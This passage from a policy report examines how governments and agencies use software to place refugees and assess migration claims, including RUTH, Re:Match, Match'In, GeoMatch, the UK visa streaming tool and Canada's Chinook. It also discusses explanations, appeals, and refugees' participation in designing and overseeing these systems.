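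Olberg and Seuken want placement officers to control how much weight families' preferences get. If an officer could change that weight between batches, families who arrived in March might have twice as much say as families who arrived in May, and neither group would know. A ministry could avoid this by publishing one weight for everybody.

### RUTH: accept this sponsor or wait for another town

The most developed attempt to put preferences into practice was for Ukrainians who needed a private sponsor to enter the United States. HIAS, the agency that used the Annie Moore placement tool, adopted a system called RUTH (Refugees Uniting Through HIAS). *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. The team considered deferred acceptance, but thought it would be inefficient if sponsors could host more than one family. Matching many families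 at once would also have made everyone wait for a batch to form.

RUTH uses queues, following a procedure that the economist Neil Thakral devised for public housing. Families join a main queue. When a sponsor signs up in Denver, for example, RUTH first looks for a suitable family in a separate queue for Denver. If there is none, it offers the sponsor to the first suitable family in the main queue. That family can accept or join the queue for its preferred place, knowing roughly how long the wait will be. If it chooses to wait, the offer passes to the next family. Suitability depends on the family's size and medical needs, and on whether its religion is compatible with the sponsor's.

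Families have a limited choice, but they understand the options. They compare a real offer with an estimated wait, and gain nothing by pretending to prefer a different place.

By mid-April 2023 RUTH had helped to relocate 40 families, or 136 people. The matched families had waited 16 days on average. The average for all families, including those without a match, was 73 days, because families joined faster than sponsors did. Four families chose to wait for San Francisco or New York, and two of them found sponsors there after 41 and 50 days. Most people who have fled a war may not care much which American city they reach first, or they may feel unable to refuse the first offer, and these figures don't show which.

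The researchers also simulated matching families in batches on the same data. Families would have got places higher on their lists if RUTH had collected applications for 80 days instead of 24, but matched families would have waited 83 days on average instead of 47. A government faces the same trade-off when it places people who are living in crowded reception centres, since a longer wait allows a better match but keeps families in the centres longer.

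Farajzadeh and colleagues have not published evidence on how the matched families fared, such as whether they found work or stayed where they were placed. HIAS staff also matched some of the 136 people by hand. RUTH therefore shows that an agency can run such a system quickly, but not that families did better because of it.

### Re:Match: ranking what a town offers

Re:Match asked people to rank features of a town instead of towns. Between April and September 2023 it moved 78 Ukrainians, in 34 households, from Poland to six German towns and cities that had helped to design the scheme. Smith, Celeste and colleagues (2024) explain in *Re:Match* that participants ranked 16 features, including German courses, job training, the size of the town and closeness to relatives. The software first excluded any town without suitable accommodation or medical support. It then scored the remaining towns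 for each household using its own rankings, and searched for the combination that gave the whole group the best total score. For ten households, that meant comparing about seven million combinations.

Re:Match did not predict anyone's chance of finding work, and employment counted only as much as a participant wanted it to. Households had a week to accept or refuse the town they were matched with. This second decision matters because a town may score highly on the features a participant prefers and still be a place they don't want to live.

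Of the people who received an offer, 42% withdrew. Most of those households gave an unrelated medical or personal emergency as the reason, and Smith and colleagues found no link between withdrawal and the quality of the match or the size of the town. Participants were already safe in Poland, so they could safely refuse, whereas an asylum seeker in a reception centre who turns down a town may have nowhere else to go.

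How often people got what they wanted depended on whether the towns had it. All the participants who gave German courses one of their three highest scores went to a town with courses at their level, though not necessarily with a free seat. Only half of those who gave a high score to quick access to private housing went to a town that could offer it, and a quarter of those who wanted to be near friends or family went to a town near them. With six towns to choose from, no algorithm could have placed many more people near relatives.

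*Transition to Stability* (Berlin Governance Platform, 2025) reports that 32 adults answered a survey after twelve months, a response rate of 68%. Of these, 72% agreed that the matching had been fair and transparent, 63% agreed that the town still seemed a good match, and 91% had stayed there. The other three had moved because they could not find affordable housing, none of them more than 80 kilometres away.

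A response rate of 68% means that about 47 adults received the survey. The share of them who thought the town a good match could be anywhere from 43% to 74%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. These figures exclude people who withdrew before the move. Staying in the town is also weak evidence of a good match, because Ukrainians who receive benefits can face restrictions on moving to another town, and the rules vary between states.

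A larger problem is that Re:Match had no comparison group. The evaluation compares its participants with a national survey of Ukrainians in Germany, in which 75% had started or finished a language course after about a year, against 91% in Re:Match. But people who answer an advertisement, sit through an interview and move country with a pilot project are probably keener than average to learn German. About 12% of participants had a job, against 18% in the national survey, but with 32 people, two more jobs would have closed that gap. Most of those without jobs were in full-time language classes.

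Because accommodation was scarce, the project could have run a better test by drawing lots among interested households, placing some by their rankings and others by the usual quotas, and comparing the two groups a year later.

### Match'In: preferences among sixty criteria

Germany's federal states normally distribute asylum seekers to municipalities mainly by quota. Match'In, a project of the universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg, worked with Hesse, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate to improve on this. The pilot included more than 20 municipalities and covered only adults travelling alone.

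*Algorithm helps to improve allocation of asylum seekers to municipalities* (2024), an account by the university FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, describes how Match'In works. Municipalities fill in a profile, and staff in the state's reception centre interview asylum seekers about their needs and skills. The software compares the two and shows how well each municipality suits the person to officials, who make the final decision. It uses over 60 criteria, covering health, qualifications, family ties, the local housing market and preferences such as hobbies or a wish to live close to nature.

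A refugee's wish is one item among sixty, and it affects a ranking that the official is free to ignore. This gives refugees much less power than choosing in turn would, but it lets officials weigh things that a ranking of towns can't express, such as somebody's need for regular dialysis.

Reinhold, Euler and colleagues (2025) wrote the project's policy paper. According to FAU's summary of the results, *“Match'In” Pilot Project*, the researchers found that municipalities suit different people differently, so matching gives a better fit than largely random allocation. People who were sceptical at first came to accept the procedure, and municipalities welcomed having a say. Collecting the data took a lot of time.

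The finding about fit is weaker than it sounds. If officials follow software that scores municipalities on sixty criteria, people will fit better on those criteria than if officials had placed them at random. The summary gives no figures on whether people placed this way found work sooner, felt more at home or moved away less. It also leaves out how many people Match'In placed, so readers can't judge how far the project's results apply elsewhere.

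A second phase runs from 2025 to 2027. Rhineland-Palatinate is paying for an extension to families, and Hesse is paying for an app in which asylum seekers enter their own details and needs. The app should save social workers time, and it might give people more control over what their records contain, especially if they can correct them later. But asylum seekers may misunderstand the questions, as some Dutch applicants did with their tablet forms. Someone who needs to stay away from a violent relative, or who wants to live in a city because they are gay, may be willing to tell a trusted social worker but not to enter it in a government app. The app would work best if it were followed by a conversation with a social worker.

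### What refugees know about the places

Critics of asking refugees for their preferences say that people can't rank towns they have never heard of, and the RUTH team found this partly true. The team first asked families to rank every location possible for them, but many left the list incomplete, and the choices below the third seemed poorly informed. It then asked families only which locations they would consider and which three they liked best. In Britain there can be hundreds of possible locations, according to Olberg and Seuken, which is too many for anyone to rank.

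Nearly half of Re:Match's participants ranked a large city as their first choice of size, and almost two-thirds put a small town last. When interviewers asked why, many said that small towns wouldn't have the services they needed. Most of them wanted to find a flat quickly, but they didn't know that this might be faster in a small town, or that there were train links to nearby cities. The interviewers began to explain both points before asking for a ranking. A participant from Kyiv, who went to the smallest of the six towns, compared the local trains to the metro at home and recommended that others "go and not be afraid".

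Giving refugees better information helps as long as it doesn't become pressure. Alajak and colleagues report that an early version of GeoMatch, made for people applying to move to Canada, served to nudge them away from the well-known cities they preferred. If a government tells refugees only about their chance of work in each place, their rankings will look like its own predictions. Families also need to know about rents, schools and how long they would wait for a flat. Some of them will then still choose the place with fewer jobs.

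Family members may also disagree with each other. In RUTH, the main applicant filled in the form for the whole family. If a husband ranks a city with construction work first but his wife would rather live near her sister, the software receives a single ranking that doesn't show their disagreement. The family formulas used for GeoMatch raise a similar problem. Match'In's researchers now have to find a rule for whole families that doesn't disadvantage anyone because of age, gender or special needs. Asking each adult separately would at least show officials where partners disagree.

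### Crowding into big cities

None of the mechanisms described here can send a city more people than it has slots for, even if refugees all choose the same few cities, as governments fear. If everyone ranks Los Angeles first, the city still receives the number it agreed to, and the rankings only affect which refugees go there. Governments do have reason to expect refugees' choices to overlap. When RUTH collected preferences from over 85 families, Los Angeles, New York and South Florida came out on top.

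Disappointment is the more realistic risk. Hainmueller says officials worry about giving refugees the false expectation that they will get their first choice, and the American simulation suggests that most would not. An agency can tell families beforehand how many people usually get one of their top three places. Knowing what a place is like beforehand also seems to help. An official in Rottenburg am Neckar, the smallest town in Re:Match, said that asylum seekers who arrive there by bus under the usual system sometimes almost want to turn round. Those who came through Re:Match already knew what the town was like.

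Preferences could also change where the slots are. Farajzadeh and colleagues simulated HIAS recruiting more sponsors in the places families wanted, and found that the queues became shorter. Governments can't move jobs and flats so easily, but they could use rankings from thousands of families to see where one more reception centre would help most.

### Rankings that reward tactics

If a system rewards tactical answers, families with a well-informed lawyer or cousin will do better than families who tell the truth. Deferred acceptance, choosing in random order, and RUTH's queues don't reward tactical answers, so agencies can honestly advise people in these systems to say what they want. Olberg and Seuken's points mechanism can reward them, and so in principle can any system that, like Re:Match, looks for the best total across a group.

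Olberg and Seuken point out that, in practice, a family would need to know a good deal about other families' rankings and the predictions to benefit from lying. A wrong guess could also leave it worse off. That may be enough protection in a one-off pilot of 34 households. But in a national system that places thousands of people every month, advisers would learn which answers work, so it seems worth accepting somewhat less total satisfaction for a rule under which families do best by answering honestly.

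These guarantees cover only the ranking. The mechanisms that aim for a share of the best possible employment total also rely on facts about each family, and a family can gain by hiding some of them. Family 1 loses A because it would do nearly as well in B. If it hid the work experience that makes it employable in B, the best possible total would be lower, and the software might place it in A. Few families could work this out, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a detail is missing from a file through carelessness.

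### When staff can set a preference aside

Any of these designs can become a formality if officials routinely overrule the result. Almost as soon as RUTH began, HIAS staff asked for the power to match, remove or pause families by hand. Farajzadeh and colleagues admit that this weakened the algorithm's guarantees, but they consider it critical because real cases involved constraints that were not in the software. They are probably right, since a sponsor may fall ill, or a family may find out that a former neighbour they fear lives in the town they were matched to.

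The power to overrule doesn't weaken families' influence if officials use it for reasons like these, and records can show whether they do. RUTH stored the manual choices and the time of each match, so HIAS could check them. Dutch officials have to give a reason when they depart from GeoMatch's advice, but the published rules don't require one when they depart from what the refugee asked for. One more field on the form would record that reason too, and monthly counts would show how often the agency refuses refugees' requests and whether it refuses some nationalities more than others.

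Some requests, such as a woman's need to stay out of her violent husband's region, shouldn't be weighed against the average score. RUTH's question about which locations a family would never consider is a simple way to identify these requests, if the software rules those locations out and staff can't override the answer without first talking to her.

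## Being told, heard and able to challenge the result

A refugee can get a mistake in a placement or asylum decision corrected only if the agency first tells her that software played a part and lets her see the data it used. She then needs a way to correct that data and a reason for the decision that is specific enough for her to answer. Someone with the power to change the decision has to listen to her, and if that person gets it wrong, an appeal has to be able to change the outcome before the harm is done.

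If each of these six steps works for 80% of the people who reach it, about 26% of people (0.8⁶) get through all six. If the agency tells only one person in ten about the software and the other five steps work perfectly, 10% get through. Real procedures are less strict than this, because a full appeal can sometimes make up for an earlier failure.

### What applicants learn in Britain and the Netherlands

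The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants that AI has summarised their interviews, and applicants can't see or correct the summaries, according to Alsherif and Deen. As of June 2026, neither of the department's two text tools appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, and the department had published no assessment of their effects on privacy or equality.

Yusuf, the invented applicant whose summary left out the warrant for his arrest, might still win on appeal. If the caseworker writes in the refusal letter that Yusuf stayed at home for six months after his release, his lawyer can compare this with the transcript, find the warrant on page 31 and take it to a tribunal. If the caseworker writes only that Yusuf's fear isn't credible, Yusuf has nothing specific to answer. Even if he wins, neither he nor the judge learns that a summary caused the mistake, so nobody checks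 the other claims the same fault may have affected.

The Home Office could send each applicant the summary before deciding the claim. Yusuf knows what he told the interviewer, so he is much more likely than a quality checker to notice that the warrant is missing. Going through a short summary with an interpreter might take half an hour, which is more than the 23 minutes the tool saves, but the caseworker would not be needed for most of it. Some applicants would add new claims, but the caseworker could identify them by checking the transcript.

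Refugees in the Netherlands get slightly more information. COA states briefly on its website that a computer system combines their data with national statistics to estimate their chances of finding work in different regions. Alajak and colleagues point out that the statement gives little detail about how the system uses the data or reaches a result, or about any right to opt out. COA's instructions to staff don't explain how to discuss the software with refugees. The interview takes place before the software suggests any regions, so refugees can't use it to object to the suggestions. The official who then picks the region takes no direct input from them.

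### The visa streaming tool

The best-known British challenge to such software concerned a "streaming tool" that the Home Office used from 2015 to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Caseworkers had to examine red applications more closely and justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The department kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave applicants with those nationalities a red rating.

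A nationality could end up on the list because of many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstays. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally good applications, but only one is on the list. If the extra scrutiny leads officers to refuse 200 applications from the listed country and 50 from the other, the next year's records will show four times as many adverse events for the listed country, which will make the list appear correct.

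The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it discriminated by nationality, that the feedback loop made it irrational, and that a red rating biased caseworkers against an application. The gap in success rates is weak evidence of caseworker bias, because a tool that worked well would also put weaker applications in the red group. The feedback loop is a more serious fault, since it could keep a nationality on the list even if its applications were no weaker than others.

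To bring the case, the charity had to know that the tool existed and that it took nationality into account. The Home Office confirmed in a letter to Foxglove that the tool used nationality, but never revealed how much weight it gave it. Because the charity was challenging the whole system, it didn't have to prove that the tool had caused any particular refusal. An individual applicant would have had to prove that, probably without knowing the tool's rating of them.

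The legal action over the visa algorithm began in October 2017, according to the immigration law website EIN. In August 2020, before any hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the algorithm but denied that it was discriminatory. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but no judge ruled on the arguments, so the case set no precedent. The department promised to carry out and disclose equality and privacy assessments for any new system, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). It has published none for the asylum text tools it introduced later. At the time of the agreement, it was already using IPIC, software that recommends people for immigration enforcement. Kapadia notes that the department doesn't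 specifically tell people when the software has recommended them.

### What Canadian applicants had to prove

Chinook, the tool that gathers information from application files for Canadian visa officers, also offers them ready-made reasons for refusal. The immigration department says it doesn't use AI to make or recommend decisions. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main challenges, all by applicants for temporary visas or permits.

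| Case | The applicant's complaint | The Federal Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | AI had produced the decision | An officer had made it |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook made the assessment unfair | Nothing showed that it had caused an omission |
| *Safarian* (2023) | The reasons were mostly standard wording | The reasons were illogical, so the refusal could not stand |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer ignored a detailed study plan | The officer had not considered the plan adequately |
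| *Mehrara* (2024) | The reasons ignored the evidence, and Chinook constrained the officer | The reasons were inadequate, but Chinook was not shown to be the cause |

Courts rejected applicants' challenges to the software but accepted challenges to the reasons given for decisions. Fasken's *Federal Court Affirms the Assistance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that one applicant, Haghshenas, argued that no decision made with the Chinook software could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input. The court did not require that explanation.

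The fullest ruling is the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, who had run a production business in Iran, wanted to study management in Canada. The officer refused her application, doubting that this was a logical step in Mehrara's career, although her study plan explained why it was. Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit about Chinook and related tools. The judge set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she rejected Mehrara's evidence, and the judge could see this without the affidavit.

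Her lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have considered all the evidence. The judge refused, but noted that applicants can rebut the presumption by pointing to important evidence that the reasons don't address. This protects people whose refusals are badly reasoned. It would protect applicants less if software wrote better reasons, because a language model could address every point in a study plan even if the officer had considered none of them.

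Applicants also have trouble connecting a mistake to the software because every day the department deletes the material Chinook generates. According to CILA, the Canadian immigration lawyers' association, the court in *Ocran* (2022) left open whether this made the official record incomplete. The judge in *Mehrara* found that the missing material was irrelevant to the officer's error but wrote that the deletions "may not reflect best practice", especially where an application has a risk indicator.

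Officers see risk indicators based on patterns that the department has found in earlier applications. One outcome it looks for is a visitor claiming asylum. Someone fleeing persecution could therefore be refused a visa, and lose a safe way to travel, partly because of other people's applications. The main case system records whether an application has an indicator, but the officer's spreadsheet is not kept. Mehrara's file had no indicator, so the court did not have to decide whether an applicant whose file had one could demand more.

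### What a useful explanation contains

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a person can demand to know about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce that decision, another court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

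The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the credit assessment firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

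The customer didn't have to prove that her score was wrong, but she had to know who had assessed her and pursue the matter through several courts. A refugee who has to move next week can't wait that long. The ruling concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so COA could argue that the right to an explanation doesn't apply if an employee really does choose the region. Greater human involvement could therefore weaken a refugee's claim to know how the software influenced the decision. The EU AI Act has wider duties to notify people and explain decisions, but they cover systems on its high-risk list, which may not include placement software.

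Agencies could still use the Court's idea of explaining what would have changed the result. Placement seems a hard case, because a family's result depends on other families. In the earlier two-family example, family 1 has a score of 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B, while family 2 has 0.45 in A and 0.15 in B. The software gives A to whichever family gains more from it, so family 1 gets A only if

s(1, A) − s(1, B) > 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

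The family's actual gain is 0.10. If its score in A stayed at 0.50, it would need a score below 0.20 in B to be sent to A. An official could tell the family that it would have gone to A if its chance of finding work in B had been under 20% instead of 40%. The family can respond, for example by pointing out that its file lists a driving licence neither partner has.

Most people would find a change in a fact about themselves easier to understand than a change in a score. The agency can find such facts by altering one entry in the file at a time and running the software again. Take the widow who wants to live near her sister in Groningen. With invented figures, her notice could be this short:

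> We plan to offer you a home in Twente from 2 June. J. de Vries, who works for COA, chose this region. A computer program suggested Twente, Drenthe and Achterhoek based on your age (52), language (Arabic), schooling (secondary) and work (none recorded). It did not use your wish to live near your sister, so your interviewer added Groningen. J. de Vries chose Twente because the program estimated your chance of finding a job within a year at 24% there and 19% in Groningen. If our records showed experience in health care, the program would have put Groningen first. If anything is wrong or missing, you can call us by 12 May and speak your own language. A different employee will answer you within a week, and you will not have to move before then.

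The sentence about health care may be the most useful, because the widow might have worked as a nurse for ten years without anyone recording it. With the two percentages, she can argue that living near her sister matters more to her than a difference of five percentage points. Some changes would be awkward for an agency to mention. If the program would have put Groningen first for an otherwise identical woman from another country, the widow can't change her nationality, but knowing this would alert her lawyer to possible discrimination.

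### Appealing a placement in Switzerland

Even a good explanation is of little use to someone who can't appeal on the point it reveals. Under the Swiss *Asylum Act of 26 June 1998*, asylum seekers may contest the canton they are assigned to only on the ground that the decision violates the principle of family unity. Family normally means a spouse or partner and children under 18. Other relatives count only in special cases, such as when one family member depends on another.

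*The Impact of Host Language Proficiency on Migrants' Employment Outcomes* (Schmid, 2023) reviewed all 130 appeals from 2008 to 2017, when officials still placed people by hand. The court allowed 15 of them (11.5%) and rejected the rest. It turned down a physically ill woman who wanted to join the adult son she had become separated from, and a woman with a serious mental illness whose brother lived in another canton. It rejected one appeal explicitly because the person had made economic arguments.

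The success rate doesn't show that the placements were sound, since the law kept most possible complaints out of court. The restriction is also a poor fit for GeoMatch. If the register listed the wrong native language for someone, the software's estimate of their chances of work could be wrong, but a worse chance of work isn't a ground for appeal. An asylum seeker can ask the State Secretariat for Migration for a change of canton at any time, according to its *Multiple applications and applying for a re-examination*. Except in cases of family unity or serious danger, though, both cantons have to agree, and Schmid found that they almost never did.

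The authority's ordinary placement software, which is separate from GeoMatch, doesn't use information about relatives already living in Switzerland. Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz (2024), in *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden*, found that staff had to add this information by hand. Staff overrode or corrected 62% of the software's proposals between March 2019 and June 2023. That figure is a poor measure of disagreement with the software, because many of the changes concerned births or placements that officials settle outside it. However, 22% of the overrides were for relatives. If an official overlooks a relative, the person has to raise this on appeal.

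In the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *F-2536/2025* (2025), a young Sri Lankan man challenged his assignment to a canton. His parents and siblings lived in the canton of Jura. At his first interview he begged to stay near his parents, and medical notes recorded that his mental health improved at weekends when he was with them. The authority sent him to the canton of Vaud with a standard form that mentioned none of this. He appealed within a week, with a lawyer from the charity Caritas, and won less than four weeks later. He had to show that he had raised his family ties and that the authority had not responded, but he didn't have to know whether software had suggested Vaud.

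The court sent the case back for a new decision with proper reasons and told the authority to change its "problematic" practice, but didn't assign him to Jura. People who win this way may have to appeal again, as a refugee did in the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *F-6184/2025* (2025) after winning her first appeal on 7 May 2025 and receiving a new decision in July.

From May 2024, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court generally let recognised refugees choose their canton, and it was still applying that rule in June 2026 in *F-3855/2026* (2026). A month later, five judges abandoned the rule in *F-1683/2025* (2026), a case brought by two Afghan sisters whom the authority had sent to Aargau although their brother lived in Zurich. The judges reasoned that the Refugee Convention gives refugees the same freedom of movement as other foreigners in the same circumstances, which doesn't include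 choosing a canton. The Swiss Refugee Council objected that the ruling could cut refugees off from relatives, education and jobs, according to EUAA (2026).

### Consent and opting out

An agency could instead ask refugees to agree to the use of software, but their agreement means little if refusing would leave them worse off. A family in a reception centre that believes refusing will delay its new home by three months will probably agree even if it distrusts the software. The family also can't properly consider a use of its data that nobody has explained. Alajak and colleagues conclude that Dutch refugees can't meaningfully consent to GeoMatch, since they are neither fully informed nor able to contest the process.

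With an opt-out, the agency uses the software unless the person asks for an official to decide without it. The value of opting out depends on how the decision is then made. A Dutch refugee who opted out of GeoMatch could have an interviewer draft a recommendation, as before. In the Swiss trial, the alternative was nearly random assignment, so opting out would have slightly reduced the average person's chance of work. Neither alternative lets families choose where to live.

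People should also be able to opt out without losing their place in the queue or having officials treat it as a sign that they have something to hide. An agency could help prevent that suspicion by having officials decide some randomly chosen cases without software, so that they couldn't tell which applicants had opted out. The randomly chosen cases would also give the agency a comparison group for testing whether the software helps.

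Alajak and colleagues would go further and allow tools like GeoMatch only as voluntary guidance, with a full explanation of how they work. Voluntary use suits placement, where a refugee can use advice about regions, but not enforcement software such as IPIC, because people facing removal would have a strong incentive to opt out. They have to rely on notice, reasons for the decision and an appeal.

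### Why governments keep the details secret

The Home Office usually refuses to release information about its AI systems on the grounds that people could use it to game them, according to Kapadia. The worry has some basis, since a family can sometimes gain under GeoMatch's rules by hiding work experience, and a precise explanation would show others how. But people can't change their nationality or age to suit a rule, and officials can check many of the facts that people might misstate. The Home Office could also tell applicants that software summarised their interviews without revealing any rule. Secrecy also delays challenges, since outsiders couldn't contest the streaming tool's feedback loop until they knew about it.

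Security is a better reason for withholding an explanation when software compares people with intelligence files, because the explanation might expose a source. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on trade secrets, a company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. A judge could examine security material in the same way, but this protects a refugee less than disclosure does, because the judge may not know which detail is wrong.

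Governments also want to avoid cost and delay. The Swiss parliament limited placement appeals so that they wouldn't prolong asylum procedures, and the judge in *Mehrara* thought court reviews would become unworkable if they had to cover every note an officer made. Both concerns are about litigation, which costs much more than a notice. If one in ten of the refugees whom GeoMatch is expected to help place each year asked for a twenty-minute explanation, those conversations would fill less than one full-time job. Some would correct mistakes that would otherwise lead to appeals.

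In May 2025 the Swiss government decided that its placement algorithm didn't need to be more transparent because the migration authority communicates regularly with the cantons, according to EUAA's *Federal Council adopts position on Council of States report* (2025). This communication may reassure a canton that it is receiving its fair share of asylum seekers, but it doesn't explain to asylum seekers why they have to live in that canton.

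## Involving refugees in design and oversight

A refugee who gets a clear notice and wins her appeal can change her own placement, but not what the software is designed to achieve. If the program ignores relatives, a widow who wants to live near her sister in Groningen has to argue for that placement, and the next refugee who wants to live near a sister has to make the same argument again. Refugees could instead raise the problem with the system's designers before it places anyone.

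### From the first idea to switching it off

| Decision | What refugees might ask for |
|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Software that finds inconsistent officials rather than doubtful applicants, or more interpreters and no software |
| The goal | Credit for living near relatives or finishing a language course, as well as for finding a job |
| The data | A new field for unpaid nursing work, or the removal of a field that could endanger someone |
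| The rules | A different family formula, or a minimum chance of work for every family |
| Testing | A trial of the forms and notices in their own languages |
| Monitoring | Published results by nationality and sex |
| Shutdown | A level of error at which the agency must stop using the system |

Early choices limit all later ones, and an agency may make them before any refugee hears of the project. Alajak and colleagues found that COA's founding document for GeoMatch already set a target for employment, but also described an algorithm that would match refugees' skills, qualifications and preferences to the regions' needs. The finished software aims only at employment. A refugee at the planning meetings might have asked what happened to the preferences.

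Refugees can also contribute after the launch, because AI systems "are not designed once and for all" (*Participatory AI*, 2025) and change as their data and users change. Refugees looking for jobs in Switzerland in 2020 and 2021, when GeoMatch's ranking of cantons was almost useless, would have noticed that employers had stopped hiring well before the official records showed it.

### Being told, being asked and having a vote

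Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on involving residents in urban renewal, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein classed the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, because officials remain free to ignore what they hear. Placation includes giving residents a few seats on a board where the other members can outvote them. Residents begin to hold real power on the sixth rung, partnership. The top two rungs are delegated power, which can include a veto, and full control.

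Suppose COA has to decide whether its software should favour regions where a refugee has relatives. Refugees could take part in several ways:

- COA informs refugees that the software ignores relatives.
- COA consults refugees about how much relatives matter, and then makes up its own mind.
- COA shares the decision with a committee, half of whose members are refugees, and adopts whatever the committee agrees.
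- COA gives refugees a veto, so that it can't launch software that ignores relatives if they object.

All four could produce the same software if COA and the refugees agree, and the difference appears when they disagree. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) similarly distinguishes consulting users from involving them as co-producers who share power over a system.

In *Meaningful Refugee Participation as Transformative Leadership*, the Global Refugee-led Network, a coalition of refugee groups from six regions of the world, defines participation as meaningful when refugees are prepared for and take part in decision-making in a way that is ethical, sustained, safe and financially supported. Participation must also give them influence, so the network considers focus groups insufficient on their own. It counts several common practices as tokenism, such as inviting refugees only for the announcement,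 asking them mainly for their stories of persecution, or reserving one seat for "the refugee perspective".

The network's definition covers things that Arnstein's ladder leaves out. For example, a refugee with a vote but no interpreter would rank high on the ladder, though she could hardly use her vote. A later version, in the Global Compact on Refugees' *Meaningful Refugee Participation (MRP) Multi-Stakeholder Pledge co-leads' definition of MRP* (2025), adds that participants should be accountable to their own communities, which matters because refugee representatives can also neglect the people they represent.

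Giving refugees more power over a decision isn't always better. Consultation is the right way to test a form, for example by asking fifty people whether they understand it. But refugees should have more say in choosing an algorithm's goal, because they and the agency may want different things.

No treaty explicitly gives refugees a right to take part in such decisions. Milner, Alio and Gardi (2022) call refugee participation an emerging norm that states have not yet established. Pittaluga and Sharifi, in *The Rule of Law and Meaningful Refugee Participation*, think human rights law, read as a whole, already supports participation, but they accept that it isn't expressly binding. Agencies often invite refugees to share views without giving them power over the result.

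In Koboko, a municipality in Uganda, refugees have formal representation in local government, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *Meaningful Refugee Participation in Practice* (2026), a summary of a December 2025 meeting. Speakers there said that most arrangements still depend on political will, individual champions and short-term funding. Swiss government speakers closed the meeting by calling for safeguards against tokenism. A few years earlier, the Swiss migration authority had tested GeoMatch on refugees without their knowledge.

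### Who took part, and what changed

| Project | Who took part | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match'In | Asylum seekers and refugee representatives, with officials, municipalities and specialists | Choosing criteria | Over 60 criteria, including health, family ties and hobbies |
| Re:Match | A focus group of people seeking protection in Germany, and six municipalities | Choosing criteria | A questionnaire on people's needs and preferences |
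| Re:Match | The Ukrainians whom it matched | Individual placement | A right to refuse the town |
| GeoMatch, Netherlands | No refugees among the listed partners | Design | Software that aims at employment |
| GeoMatch, generally | Refugees, in interviews | After placement | No specific change in the developers' account |

The German pilot project Match'In involved refugees early. FAU's *Presentation of Initial Results from the Ongoing Pilot Project “Match’In”* names refugee representatives among the collaborators, and Match'In describes asylum seekers as "experts in their own right". But the project credits its criteria to all contributors jointly, so outsiders cannot tell which ones asylum seekers proposed or whether officials rejected any. Choosing the criteria also gives people less power than deciding how much each one counts. Match'In's software is freely accessible, so a refugee organisation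 with a programmer could examine it.

According to the Berlin Governance Platform's *Re:Match as an innovative tool for the relocation of protection seekers* (2024), the six municipalities in Re:Match helped to develop the matching criteria and defined their own capacities and needs. A focus group of people seeking protection also worked on the criteria. Refugees could refuse the software's matches, but municipalities could not. The organisers say that extending the project beyond Ukrainians would mean reconsidering refugees' choice to accept or reject a match, although they want to preserve people's agency as far as they can.

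In the Netherlands, COA's founding document for GeoMatch lists three partners: the Immigration Policy Lab, the national statistics office and the auditor Deloitte. Alajak and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention refugees, the Dutch Refugee Council or the municipalities that would receive people. This doesn't prove that nobody spoke to a refugee, but after reading the project's papers, the researchers concluded that refugees were "subjects without agency" in it. The document also presents transparency mainly as a way to strengthen COA's credibility, not as something COA owes refugees.

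GeoMatch's developers learn from the caseworkers who use it through focus groups, surveys and regular meetings, according to Stanford University, and its director, Michael Hotard, says its best features come from people who make migration decisions every day. Refugees mainly give interviews after placement, but they might have changed the tool as much as the caseworkers did if they had been involved in its design. For example, the developers left people who had moved to another region out of the Dutch data. A group of refugees might have thought those moves were the most informative part of the records and asked why people had left.

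Designers who talk of putting users first often mean the officials who operate the software. *Human-Centered Computing in Legal NLP* (Barale, 2022) proposes software to help people who work on refugee claims, using about 20,000 Canadian decisions. It describes asylum seekers as essential interested parties and includes dignity among the measures of success, but the planned interviews are with about ten legal professionals and no asylum seekers. Lawyers can judge whether the tool finds the right precedent, but they are less likely than applicants to know which interview question made an applicant stop talking.

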